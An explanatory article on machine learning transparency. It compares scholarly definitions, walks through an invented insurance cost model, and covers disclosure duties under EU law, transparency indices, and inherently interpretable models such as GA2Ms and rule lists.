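# Model transparency: what to reveal about a model's design, processing, learning and feature interactions

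## What it means for a model to be transparent

In machine learning, transparency is the extent to which people can know a model's design, how it turns an input into an output, and how training produced it. A model can score well on test data while much of this remains unknown. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma than for other patients. The prediction matched the records because hospitals had treated asthma patients more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed care first, asthma patients would have lost the treatment that kept their risk low. Someone could find this problem by examining what the model learned about asthma, but not by measuring its accuracy on the old records.

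### Models, inputs and parameters

A model is a function that takes an input and returns a prediction. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, write it as f_θ(x), where x is the input and θ stands for the parameters, the numbers inside the function that come from past data. Each piece of information in the input is an input feature, such as an applicant's age, a word in a text or a patch of an image. The output is usually called a prediction even when it isn't about the future, as when a model labels a photograph.

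Training, or fitting, is the procedure that sets a model's parameters. In supervised learning, the most common kind, training uses examples with known answers and adjusts the parameters until the predictions come close to those answers. Programmers decide how an ordinary rule-based program will treat each case. Beisbart and Räz (2022) point out in *Philosophy of science at sea* that the makers of a learning system, by contrast, specify only how it learns, so they can end up knowing little about what it learned.

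An invented health insurer supplies a model small enough to print. It predicts a customer's yearly cost, in thousands of dollars, as

cost = 5 + 10S + 2B + 20SB

S is 1 for a smoker and 0 for anyone else. B is 1 for a person with a body-mass index (BMI) of 30 or more, and 0 otherwise. BMI is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres, and the World Health Organization defines adult obesity as a BMI of 30 or more (UN News, *At least one in eight people now obese*, 2024). The model has two input features, S and B, and four parameters: 5, 10, 2 and 20. Of the insurer's customers, 20% smoke and 50% have a BMI of 30 or more. The two are independent, so smokers are no more likely than other customers to have a high BMI.

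| Customer | S | B | Share of customers | Predicted cost ($ thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-smoker, BMI under 30 | 0 | 0 | 40% | 5 |
| Non-smoker, BMI 30 or more | 0 | 1 | 40% | 7 |
| Smoker, BMI under 30 | 1 | 0 | 10% | 15 |
| Smoker, BMI 30 or more | 1 | 1 | 10% | 37 |

The average prediction over all customers is 10.

The numbers are made up, but the same pattern appears in real data. The statistics exercise *Interactions* uses a public dataset of the medical charges of 1,338 Americans in 2003. *Collecting data, exploring and preparing the data*, an anonymous worked regression on those records, has the same four terms. It gives a base charge of $7,977, plus $13,386 for smoking, $866 for a BMI of 30 or more, and a further $19,329 for people with both.

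### Lipton: can a person follow it?

Much later writing starts from Lipton's account, which looks for transparency in the whole model, in its parts and in its training.

A model as a whole is simulatable if a person could take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. The insurer's model qualifies because a clerk can do the sum in their head. "Reasonable" is subjective, but Lipton argues that human capacity is limited enough that interpretations should differ by no more than a few orders of magnitude. No type of model is automatically simulatable, since a linear model with enough inputs, or a deep enough decision tree, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

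Decomposability requires that a person can state the meaning of each input, parameter and calculation. In the insurer's model, 5 is the predicted cost of a non-smoker with a BMI under 30, 2 is the amount a high BMI adds for a non-smoker, 10 is the amount smoking adds for someone with a BMI under 30, and 20 is the further amount for a customer who smokes and has a high BMI. It is easy to get these meanings slightly wrong. For example, "smoking adds 10" is false for the half of smokers who have a high BMI, because for them it adds 30.

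Lipton also warns that the weights of a linear model can shift with the choice of features, and in regressions on the real insurance records, one weight even changes sign. In the four-term regression, a high BMI adds $866 to a non-smoker's charges. In a larger regression on the same page, which adds age, sex, region, number of children and BMI itself as a number, the same coefficient is minus $1,000. Neither figure is a mistake. A parameter's meaning depends on what else is in the model, and in the larger regression the numeric BMI term already carries part of BMI's effect.

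Algorithmic transparency, in Lipton's sense, concerns training. A procedure is transparent if people understand how it reaches its solution and whether it would reach the same one again. Suppose the insurer used least squares, which picks the parameters that minimize the sum of squared errors on past customers. With four parameters and four kinds of customer, anyone can tell in advance that the model will predict each group's average cost. If every group has at least one member, exactly one set of parameters does this, so a second analyst with the same records will get the same four numbers.

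A neural network is less transparent. It consists of layers of simple units, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the products and a constant, and passes the total through a simple function, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. The weights and constants are the parameters, and the largest networks have billions of them, far too many for anyone to work through by hand. The parameters also have no stated meaning, though the inputs may. Lipton counts the inputs in networks' favor, since networks tend to take raw words or pixels, while linear models often need heavily engineered inputs to compete.

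Two small networks show why. The first has three units that compute max(0, S), max(0, B) and max(0, S + B − 1), and its output is 5 plus 10, 2 and 20 times those values, respectively. The second has units that compute max(0, S − B), max(0, B − S) and max(0, S + B − 1), and its output is 5 plus 10, 2 and 32 times those values. Both reproduce all four of the insurer's predictions, so prediction error gives no reason to prefer either. Each has 13 parameters, whereas the formula has four. The last weight is the extra cost of having both risk factors in the first network, but the whole excess over the base cost in the second. A person can still work this out with so few units, but it is harder in a network of ordinary size, where the weights are long decimals that nobody chose.

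Lipton wrote in 2016 that nobody understood why the heuristic procedures for training deep networks worked so well, or could guarantee beforehand that they would work on a new problem. Lipton also pointed out that humans have none of these forms of transparency.

### Roscher and colleagues: can the designer describe and justify it?

In *Explainable Machine Learning for Scientific Insights and Discoveries*, Roscher, Bohn and colleagues (2019) call an approach transparent if its designer can describe and motivate the processes that extract parameters from training data and produce outputs from new data. They divide transparency into model transparency (someone can write down the structure and the relation between input and output), design transparency (the designer can give reasons for the choices) and algorithmic transparency (the learning procedure is clear and leads reproducibly to its solution).

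A clerk can compute the insurer's model mentally, and both the model and its algorithm are easily transparent. Its design may still be opaque, because the formula doesn't include the reasons behind it. The WHO definition of obesity gives some reason to cut BMI at 30, but doctors use that threshold for diagnosis, and costs need not change there. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) provides better support, from a model trained on the real insurance data. In that model, smoking had a large effect of its own, plus an effect that depended on the person's other features and changed sign at a BMI of 30. The insurer should also explain why it left out age, because adding age and the other features in the worked regressions raised the share of variation in charges that the model accounts for from 76% to 87%.

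Roscher and colleagues consider neural networks transparent in some respects but not others. The model itself is transparent because its equations can be written down. A layer is transparent in design if the designer chose it from knowledge of the subject, but designers commonly set the number and size of layers by trial and habit. The learning algorithm is easy to write down, but settings such as the learning rate (how far each step moves the parameters) are also chosen heuristically. Training can settle in any of several local minima, parameter settings that no small change improves, so another run will usually end with different parameters. They contrast this with kernel methods, which predict from a new case's similarity to the training cases and have a unique solution, though the designer may have no good reason for the chosen measure of similarity.

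### Creel: what does the system do, in code and on the day?

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel (2020) distinguishes three kinds of transparency in scientific computing. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm the system carries out. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code implements that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on a particular occasion, including its hardware and data. A system can have any one of these without the others.

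The insurer's formula gives only functional transparency. Suppose the code rounds BMI to a whole number before comparing it with 30. A smoker with a BMI of 29.6 then gets a prediction of 37 instead of 15, and only someone who knows the code will see why. Or suppose the formula and code are both correct, but a branch office enters heights in centimetres instead of metres. A smoker who weighs 100 kilograms and is 1.75 metres tall has a BMI of about 33, but the program computes 0.003, sets B to 0 and returns 15. This error shows up only in a record of that run.

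Creel's own examples are of this type. Cosmologists found coding errors in standard software only when they compared two packages that were supposed to compute the same thing. Cosmic rays flip bits in the detectors of balloon-borne telescopes, which nobody can discover by reading the program.

Creel also objects to simulatability because working through one input shows only one path through a program, and that path may be unusually simple, such as one that stops immediately with an error message. A person can check all four possible inputs to the insurer's model. Checking every input is impractical for most programs, so people need to know how the parts relate.

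Creel grants that one could in principle trace how every unit in a neural network, at least a smaller one, responds to a new image, and so predict the classification. The observer would still not know why the network classified the image correctly or how much each unit contributed, so Creel concludes that the network lacks functional transparency.

### Where the accounts disagree

Roscher and colleagues call a network transparent as a model at roughly the level where Lipton and Creel find it opaque. All of them accept that the equations exist and that a computer follows them step by step, and none of them thinks that this reveals what the parameters stand for. They disagree about how much is required for a model to count as transparent. Roscher and colleagues require only that the equations can be written down, which is true of any network once its owner releases it, so their sense of transparency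 is best treated as a precondition for the others. Beisbart and Räz point out that scientists can know all the parameters of a network and still not understand its behaviour, because the interactions among so many units are too complex to map onto anything people recognize in the data.

There is more agreement about training. Lipton and Roscher et al. both say that simpler methods have a unique, provable solution and that deep networks do not. Creel instead distinguishes two algorithms in a learning system, the one that does the learning and the one it produces, and notes that people may know the first well and the second hardly at all.

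Each account also leaves something out. Lipton's doesn't cover the designer's reasons or the mistyped height, while Roscher and colleagues cover the reasons and Creel covers the height. Someone who has to judge a real system needs all of this, which is a good argument for defining transparency broadly, as how far people can know a model's design, processing and learning. Because "our model is transparent" could mean almost any of the things above, anyone who makes such a claim should also say which definition they are using, as Lipton advises.

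### Interpretability, explainability and post-hoc explanation

The related terms "interpretability" and "explainability" are used even less consistently. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds that some authors distinguish between them while others use them interchangeably. In *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), an interview study, 10 of 15 participants associated explainability with a model's outputs, regardless of its internal workings, and 10 of 15 associated interpretability with those workings. Gambhir and colleagues also associate interpretability with a model's structure, but use explainability only for linking that structure to knowledge of the field. Beisbart and Räz treat the two terms as synonyms. Lucic, Srikumar and colleagues (2021), in *A Multistakeholder Approach Towards Evaluating AI Transparency Mechanisms*, use transparency as the broader term, covering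 both the model's behaviour and the process that built it, and explainability to mean putting insights about these into a form that a particular person can understand.

Even "algorithmic transparency" has more than one meaning. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) uses it for the procedure by which a finished model produces its output, while Lipton uses it for the training. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey about large language models, takes transparency to mean openness, where the developer discloses the parameters and users can observe features such as filters and calls to other tools. Openness addresses secrecy, which Creel sets aside to study systems that even their skilled makers don't understand. A company can end secrecy by publishing, but publishing a billion parameters does little to make such a system easier to understand.

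The distinction that matters most in practice is between transparency and post-hoc explanation. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that someone produces after training, and it need not follow the model's own steps. One well-known method, LIME, fits a simple linear model to the behaviour of a complicated one near a single case. Applied to a diagnostic system, it might list "sneeze, headache, no fatigue" for a doctor as the reasons for a flu diagnosis. As Creel observes, the diagnostic system itself never builds such a list.

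Sources disagree on whether a post-hoc explanation such as LIME's list counts as transparency. *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* (2019) excludes it, because the user must readily understand the model and the explanation must map directly to how the model decides. Lipton also puts post-hoc methods in a separate category and warns that they can yield plausible but misleading explanations. Creel counts LIME's list as a coarse, local gain in functional transparency. The answer depends on the explanation's faithfulness, meaning how closely it matches what the model computes, which has to be tested. Keeping the categories separate is safer, because an untested explanation is then less likely to be mistaken for a view of the model. Suppose the insurer tells a smoker with a BMI of 35 that the prediction of 37 is high "because you smoke". This is true but leaves out that the same smoker with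 a BMI of 29 would get 15.

### What a disclosure has to answer

Publishing the insurer's formula would show only how the model processes an input, and only if the code matches the formula. A regulator or customer could reasonably also ask how the insurer designed the model, including who chose these two features and the cut-off at 30, and why. They could also ask how the model learned, including which records and procedure the insurer used and whether a second run would give the same parameters.

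They could also ask which inputs matter and how those inputs combine, which the formula answers less fully than it appears to. A smoker with a high BMI gets a prediction 32 above that of a non-smoker with a BMI under 30. Smoking alone adds 10 and high BMI alone adds 2. The other 20 is added only when both are present, and the formula doesn't determine how to divide it between them.

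## Deciding what to disclose about the design, and to whom

In a design record, the people who built a model write down what they chose and why. This takes no analysis of the trained model, but they have to do it while someone still remembers the reasons. In a few years the insurer's staff will still find the number 30 in their code, but they may not know who picked it.

### What goes into a design record

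The record begins with the model's purpose, meaning what it predicts, for which people, and what decision depends on the prediction. A model that is fine for one purpose can be dangerous for another, like the pneumonia model in Lipton's example.

The next item is the objective function, the quantity that training minimizes or maximizes. The choice of objective changes the predictions. Suppose that five smokers with a high BMI cost 20, 25, 30, 35 and 75 thousand dollars. Least squares predicts the group's average, 37 thousand. If the insurer minimized the sum of absolute errors instead, the same formula and records would give the median, 30 thousand. A few customers with very large bills pull the average up, and premiums based on the median would not cover the claims. The insurer therefore has a good reason for using least squares and can state it in one line.

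The record then lists the input features, where each one comes from, and its preprocessing, which is everything done to the raw information before it reaches the model. For B, that means computing BMI and comparing it with 30. Units and rounding belong here because both of the insurer's errors in the previous section (the rounded BMI and the height in centimetres) arose at this step. The record can also usefully list the features that the designers considered but left out.

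Architecture is the form of the function, such as the terms in a formula or the layers in a network and how they connect. Hyperparameters are settings the designer fixes before training, such as the learning rate. Least squares has no hyperparameters in the usual sense, but the insurer's cut-off is similar because a person set it and training never changed it.

Each of these entries needs a reason. Roscher and colleagues ask whether the designer can describe and motivate the approach. It helps to apply that test to each entry, because a designer can easily describe a choice but fail to motivate it.

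### A choice that is stated but not justified

Their example is the kernel, a kernel method's formula for similarity. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, x′) = exp(−d² / 2ℓ²)

where d is the Euclidean (straight-line) distance between the two cases and ℓ is a length scale that sets how quickly similarity falls as distance grows.

Suppose the insurer switched to this method, described each customer by age in years, BMI and smoking (0 or 1), and set ℓ to 5. Two customers who differ only by five years of age would have a similarity of exp(−25/50), or about 0.61. So would two who differ only by five points of BMI. A smoker and a non-smoker of the same age and BMI would have a similarity of exp(−1/50), or about 0.98, so the method would treat them as nearly identical, although smoking affects costs more than anything else the insurer knows about them. If someone re-entered ages in decades,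 the similarity of the two customers five years apart would rise from 0.61 to 0.995.

The entry "Gaussian kernel, Euclidean distance, length scale 5" is accurate, and an analyst with the data could rebuild the model from it. But it doesn't explain why five years should count as much as five points of BMI. Roscher and colleagues suggest basing the distance measure on knowledge of the subject. In Gaussian process regression, one kind of kernel method, the designer can also estimate settings such as the length scale ℓ from the data, by finding the values that make the observed costs most probable. Roscher and colleagues describe this as a shift from design transparency to algorithmic transparency, because a procedure that anyone can inspect replaces the designer's reason. That seems acceptable if the designer records it, though the procedure explains only the value of ℓ and not why the kernel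 is Gaussian.

The reason for a design choice can be simple. "We tried three values and kept the one with the lowest error on new customers" is a good entry. "Default setting, never tested" doesn't justify the choice, but a reviewer who reads it knows where to look.

### A record for the insurer's model

| Item | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Predict a customer's medical costs for the coming year, to set premiums; not for decisions about treatment | Premiums must cover claims; past costs reflect the care people got, not the care they needed |
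| Objective | Least squares | Gives each group's average cost |
| Inputs | Smoking (S) and high BMI (B), from the application form | Best two predictors among the form's questions |
| Inputs left out | Age, sex | None on file |
| Preprocessing | Weight in kilograms, height in metres, no rounding; B = 1 from a BMI of 30 | WHO threshold for obesity; nobody compared other cut-offs |
| Architecture | Constant, S, B and the product SB | Smokers with a high BMI cost 20 more than the separate effects predict |
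| Hyperparameters | None except the cut-off | See preprocessing |
| Version | 1.0, with a dated list of later changes | Lets a customer's quote be matched to the model behind it |

The omission of age fails the test, and the cut-off only partly passes. An insurer should not make these two rows look better before showing anyone the table, because they are where a reviewer is most likely to find an improvement.

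### Who needs which part

The developers who maintain the model need the whole record, plus the alternatives that failed, so that nobody repeats them. An auditor needs the same record, along with the code, the training data and permission to run the model, to check whether the record is right. For example, an auditor could refit the insurer's model with cut-offs of 28 and 32 to see whether 30 is justified. Because regulators have to hold many firms to the same rules, they need a fixed format and signed, dated test reports more than developers do.

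A firm that deploys someone else's model mainly needs to know the model's purpose, input specifications, known limits and version. It also needs enough information to choose a model. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) score both the provider's transparency and the quality of the model's work in *MÖVE*, a benchmark of 39 language models for German public administration. In their experience, public bodies often choose a model because of media coverage or the provider's home country.

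The person affected, such as the customer with a prediction of 37, needs to know which facts about them the model used, whether those facts were right, and what would have changed the result. Most of the table is of little use to them.

Much of this is based on common sense rather than evidence, and people may not want what designers imagine they want. In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 400 people about generative AI between October 2025 and April 2026. The sample had 250 end-users, 94 builders (developers and product staff) and 56 policymakers. Respondents rated the importance of 13 transparency features, such as source citations, confidence indicators and independent audits, and reported whether a tool they used offered each one.

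| | End-users | Policymakers | Builders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average importance, rescaled to 0–100 | 82 | 83 | 84 |
| Average share who found a feature available | 47% | 60% | 65% |
| Current practice reflects their needs "very well" | 28% | 49% | 53% |
| Had heard of model cards | 32% | 70% | 76% |

End-users, policymakers and builders wanted transparency about equally and mostly for the same purposes, above all accuracy and privacy, but they differed in how much they thought they were getting. Importance exceeded perceived availability by about 35 points for end-users, 23 for policymakers and 19 for builders. The widest gap among end-users was 55 points, for confidence indicators, compared with about 30 points for the same feature in each of the other two groups.

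What people wanted also depended on the task. In a low-stakes scenario, 12% of end-users put a statement of the system's limits among their three most useful features, compared with 44% when the scenario was a health question. Among builders, 56% picked at least one feature related to matters such as evaluations and audits when judging an answer, and 77% did when choosing between models. This supports sorting disclosures by the decision a reader faces, not just by job title.

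Smith and colleagues interpret the gaps as a sign of builders' power, since builders have the most say in which features exist. The survey is consistent with this interpretation but can't establish it, because it measured which features people believed were available. For example, among those who gave a definite answer, 80% of builders but only 66% of end-users said that their tool provided privacy information. The most likely explanation, which Smith and colleagues also give, is that builders know where to look. Many respondents didn't know whether a feature was available (121 of the 400 for independent audits), and the percentages exclude these answers. The end-users were also people who choose to use AI tools, unlike a customer whose premium depends on a model they never see.

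The model card is the field's standard short document about a model, though two thirds of the end-users had never heard of it. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed it in 2019, with headings for intended use, performance in different groups of people, evaluation data, training data and ethical concerns. It is a good format for a deploying firm, but it has no heading for the reasons behind design choices, so a developer can complete every section without explaining the insurer's cut-off.

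### What EU law requires in the file

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, comes close to making Roscher and colleagues' test a legal duty for "high-risk" systems. These are either safety components of regulated products or systems for uses listed in the Act's Annex III. The list includes pricing life and health insurance, so the insurer's model would be high-risk in Europe, assuming that such a simple formula counts as an AI system.

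Providers of high-risk systems must keep technical documentation, and the European Commission's text of *Annex IV* lists the minimum it must contain. The list includes the system's intended purpose, the general logic of its algorithms, what it is designed to optimize, the relevance of the different parameters, the main classification choices, and "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made". It also includes the origin of the training data, specifications for the input data, signed and dated test reports, expected accuracy for specific groups of people, and changes over the system's lifetime. The insurer's table covers several of these items, but it has no test results and doesn't give the model's accuracy for specific groups, such as older customers.

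This file is for national authorities and the bodies that certify products. The public has no general right to see it. An amendment, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), allows smaller companies to supply the same elements on a simplified form.

These duties don't bind anyone yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Lawmakers delayed them mainly because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one of the harmonized standards, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline (2025), which its research service keeps up to date. Systems already in use before the new dates are exempt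 until their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An insurer that introduced its model before December 2027 and never significantly changed its design might never have to write the file.

General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have their own chapter in the Act. It has applied since 2 August 2025, and the law firm Steptoe confirms that the 2026 amendments didn't suspend it. Developers of models released before that date have until August 2027 to comply. Article 53 requires different information for different audiences. The Commission's AI Office can request documentation of the architecture, the number of parameters, the training process and, again, the key design choices and the reasons for them. Firms that build products on the model get a shorter document that covers its architecture, size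 and input limits but not the reasons for the design choices. The public gets a summary of the training content. Developers of models under a free and open-source licence don't have to provide the first two documents unless the Act classes the model as posing systemic risk.

### What an affected person can demand

Under Article 86, in the European Commission's consolidated text, a person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This applies when the decision rests on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III and has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must provide the explanation, so a firm that buys a model needs enough information from the seller to do so.

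*Enlightenment 4.0* (Sozialministerium, 2025), a consumer manual from Austria's social ministry, gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date of this right. The 2026 amendments kept that date but postponed the section that classifies systems as high-risk. A customer who invoked Article 86 today could therefore be told that, legally, no high-risk system exists yet. It is unclear how a court would rule on that argument.

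An older right, in the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), may matter more for now. It entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to reach that result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data about them would have led to a different result.

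The insurer could easily do this by telling a smoker with a BMI of 33 that the prediction is 37, that it would be 7 for a non-smoker with the same BMI, and that it would be 15 for a smoker with a BMI under 30. This is shorter than explaining how to read the formula and far more informative than "because you smoke". For a model with hundreds of inputs, someone has to decide which changes to mention, and the ruling gives little guidance on that.

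Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and an article from the research programme AlgoSoc argues that it may have limited practical effect alongside the GDPR. The GDPR right concerns solely automated decisions, although the Court has read this to include a credit score on which a lender heavily relies. Article 86 also covers decisions that a clerk makes after looking at the model's output. What counts as a "clear and meaningful" explanation remains open. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the Act for using transparency, explainability and interpretability interchangeably, which it sees as a liability risk for companies. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumers' organization BEUC, proposes as a practical standard that the explanation must enable people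 to challenge the decision effectively.

American credit law requires less detail but is more definite. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them. The lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and it doesn't require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. If the same rule covered the insurer, "smoking, body-mass index" would satisfy it. The customer could check both facts but would not learn that the combination accounts for most of the increase. Lenders also have to work out which reasons were principal, which is an attribution problem.

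### What developers of large models disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, has graded the developers of large general-purpose models since 2023. Each company gets one point for each of 100 indicators it satisfies, which cover topics from training data and computing power to the model's effects after release. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95 in 2025, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

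Part of the drop in scores comes from changes in how they were measured. The 2025 edition added new indicators, so a company could lose points without disclosing any less, and it graded some companies, including xAI, for the first time. But companies do withhold a lot. Smith and colleagues note that many don't share even a model's size and architecture, and that training data remains especially opaque. They list competition and the risk of copyright claims among the possible motives.

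A developer could comply fully with the EU's rules for general-purpose models and still score badly on the Index, because the Index covers only public information and most of the documentation the rules require goes to the AI Office or to business customers. A high score doesn't prove design transparency, since scores depend mainly on whether developers disclose facts, not on whether they defend the choices behind them.

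Smaller developers do no better on average. In a 2024 analysis of 32,111 model cards, Weixin Liang and colleagues found that developers filled in the section on training most consistently and those on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least. A deploying firm most needs information about limitations, and end-users in the survey asked for it once the question concerned their health.

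## Choosing a model that people can read directly

A model's architecture largely determines how transparent it can be. People can see how some models process their inputs by reading the model itself, without a separate explanation. Researchers call these interpretable, inherently interpretable or glass-box models. They work best on tabular data, where each row is a case and each column is an input feature with a plain meaning.

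### The main forms

A linear model multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds up the results. It is sparse if most of the weights are zero, which leaves the reader few features to consider. If the insurer fitted a linear model by least squares, without a term for the combination of smoking and high BMI, it would get

cost = 3 + 20S + 6B

This is simpler than the original formula but less accurate. It predicts 29 for smokers with a high BMI, whose costs average 37, and 23 for other smokers, whose costs average 15.

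A scoring system is a sparse linear model whose weights are small whole numbers, or points. Doctors have developed hundreds of them by hand (Rudin, 2018, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*). But points can lose information. If the insurer gave one point for smoking and one for a high BMI, everyone with one point would get the same prediction, 8.6, although non-smokers with a high BMI cost 7 and smokers without one cost 15.

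A rule list is a series of if-then statements that a person reads in order. The insurer's rule list would be "If the customer smokes and has a high BMI, predict 37; otherwise, if they smoke, predict 15; otherwise, if they have a high BMI, predict 7; otherwise, predict 5." A decision tree asks one question at a time, and each answer leads to another question or to a prediction. Both forms can reproduce the insurer's model exactly.

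It is easy to read a short rule list but hard to find the best one. Rudin sets the task as minimizing

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

When λ is 0.01, a rule is kept only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Older methods add conditions one by one and can end up with 200 when five would be enough. The CORELS algorithm finds the best rule list, and a related algorithm, RiskSLIM, finds the best scoring system with points between −10 and 10.

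### Additive models with pairs

A generalized additive model (GAM) replaces each weight with a curve, so the effect of age, for example, can be flat until 50 and then rise. A GA2M also includes functions of two features. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, writes it as

g(y) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here y is the prediction, β₀ is a constant, each fᵢ is a function of one feature, and each fᵢⱼ is a function of a pair of features. A reader can view each fᵢ as a line graph and each fᵢⱼ as a heat map. The function g depends on the task. When the model predicts costs, g leaves y unchanged, and when it predicts probabilities, g is usually the log-odds, log(y / (1 − y)).

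The insurer's formula is such a model, with a constant of 5, single-feature functions 10S and 2B, and one pair function, 20SB.

The best-known GA2M is the explainable boosting machine (EBM). It builds each single-feature function from many small decision trees. Each tree uses only that feature and corrects part of the error that the earlier trees left. Adding up a feature's trees gives its graph.

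A hundred features form 4,950 pairs, far too many to read. Yin Lou, Rich Caruana and colleagues proposed a way to choose among them in 2013:

1. Fit the single-feature functions alone, then hold them fixed.
2. Subtract the prediction from the true answer for every training case, which gives the residuals.
3. For each pair, cut both features at one point, which sorts the cases into four groups. Predict each group's average residual, and record how much this reduces the squared error with the best choice of cuts.
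4. Rank the pairs by this reduction, keep the top ones, and fit a full pair function for each to the residuals.

On the insurer's records, the first step gives the linear model above, 3 + 20S + 6B. The average residuals are 2 for non-smokers with a BMI under 30, −2 for non-smokers with a high BMI, −8 for smokers with a BMI under 30, and 8 for smokers with a high BMI. Smoking and BMI are the only pair of features, and every customer falls into one of these four groups, so adding a pair function with these four values corrects every group's prediction.

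The result makes the same predictions as the original formula, but smoking now adds 20, its average effect over all customers, instead of 10, its effect at a low BMI. Both versions are correct, and anyone who publishes such a model should say which one they used. The same choice arises when measuring interactions in any other kind of model.

### How a readable model exposed the asthma pattern

The pneumonia model in Lipton's example comes from a 1990s project. Researchers trained several kinds of model on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate. Another model consisted of rules, one of which was that asthma lowers the risk of death.

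Doctors could see that this was medically wrong, because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The pattern appeared in the data because hospitals treated asthma patients more aggressively, usually admitting them immediately and often putting them in intensive care.

The neural network had learned from the same records, so it had probably picked up the same pattern. The researchers could have corrected it for asthma, but they were more worried about similar patterns that no rule had happened to reveal. They decided not to use the network on patients and preferred a less accurate logistic regression, a linear model for probabilities.

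In 2015, Caruana and colleagues fitted a GA2M to pneumonia records. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, but this time anyone could see it in the graph for that feature. Chronic lung disease and a history of heart disease also lowered the predicted risk, probably for the same reason. Since each function is separate, an expert can set the one for asthma to zero or redraw it without changing the rest of the model.

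The pattern was correct as a forecast of deaths under the usual care. To recognize the danger of using it to guide care, someone reading the model also had to know that asthma is dangerous and that the forecast would influence who got care. Without that knowledge, a reader could have wrongly concluded from the same graph that asthma protects people.

### Rudin's argument

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argues that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions, such as those about bail or medical treatment, instead of black boxes with explanations added afterward. Rudin calls a model a black box if it is secret or too complicated to understand.

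Rudin's first reason is that a post-hoc explanation can't match the black box in every case; if it did, people wouldn't need the black box. If an explanation agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the user may not know which ones. An explanation can also match the model's outputs while using different features. For example, American courts use a proprietary score called COMPAS to predict re-arrest. ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that race is correlated with age and criminal history, so it could help to predict the scores even if COMPAS never used it.

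Black boxes are also harder to use properly. COMPAS doesn't account for the seriousness of the current charge, so judges have to allow for that themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know this. It also requires over 130 items of information. If clerks mistype 1% of items, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error.

Finally, Rudin denies that readable models are necessarily less accurate. CORELS produced a list of three rules that predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, it had similar rates of true and false positives to COMPAS. This is good evidence against buying COMPAS, but weaker evidence about machine learning, because experts designed COMPAS by hand. A better example is Rudin's work on failures in New York's power grid.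 On a fixed dataset, the performance of different algorithms differed by at most 1%. Being able to read the results helped the team correct the data, which improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did.

Rudin also offers a theoretical reason to expect accurate readable models. The Rashomon set is the set of all models that are almost as accurate as the best one. Limited data often leave this set large, and a large and varied set probably includes a simple model. This argument isn't a proof, and it should apply least when data are plentiful and contain little noise, since fewer models then come close to the best. When many models fit equally well, they can also imply different explanations of the same case, so a readable model may be a poor guide to what drives costs or crime, even though it shows how it computes its own predictions.

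Rudin proposes that regulators ban black boxes for certain decisions when a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require organizations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task.

### What readability costs in accuracy

Koike compared several models on six public datasets. For the first three datasets in the table, the numbers are typical prediction errors, so lower is better. For the others, they are AUCs, so higher is better. An AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The last column gives the better result from two black boxes, a neural network and XGBoost, which adds up the predictions of many decision trees.

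| Dataset | Linear | EBM without pairs | EBM with pairs | Better black box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices (error) | 0.728 | 0.550 | 0.462 | 0.469 |
| Bike rentals (error) | 141.9 | 99.8 | 49.4 | 40.6 |
| Wine quality (error) | 0.755 | 0.698 | 0.667 | 0.633 |
| Titanic survival (AUC) | 0.855 | 0.857 | 0.865 | 0.852 |
| Adult (AUC) | 0.907 | 0.928 | 0.929 | 0.928 |
| Diabetes (AUC) | 0.825 | 0.829 | 0.831 | 0.824 |

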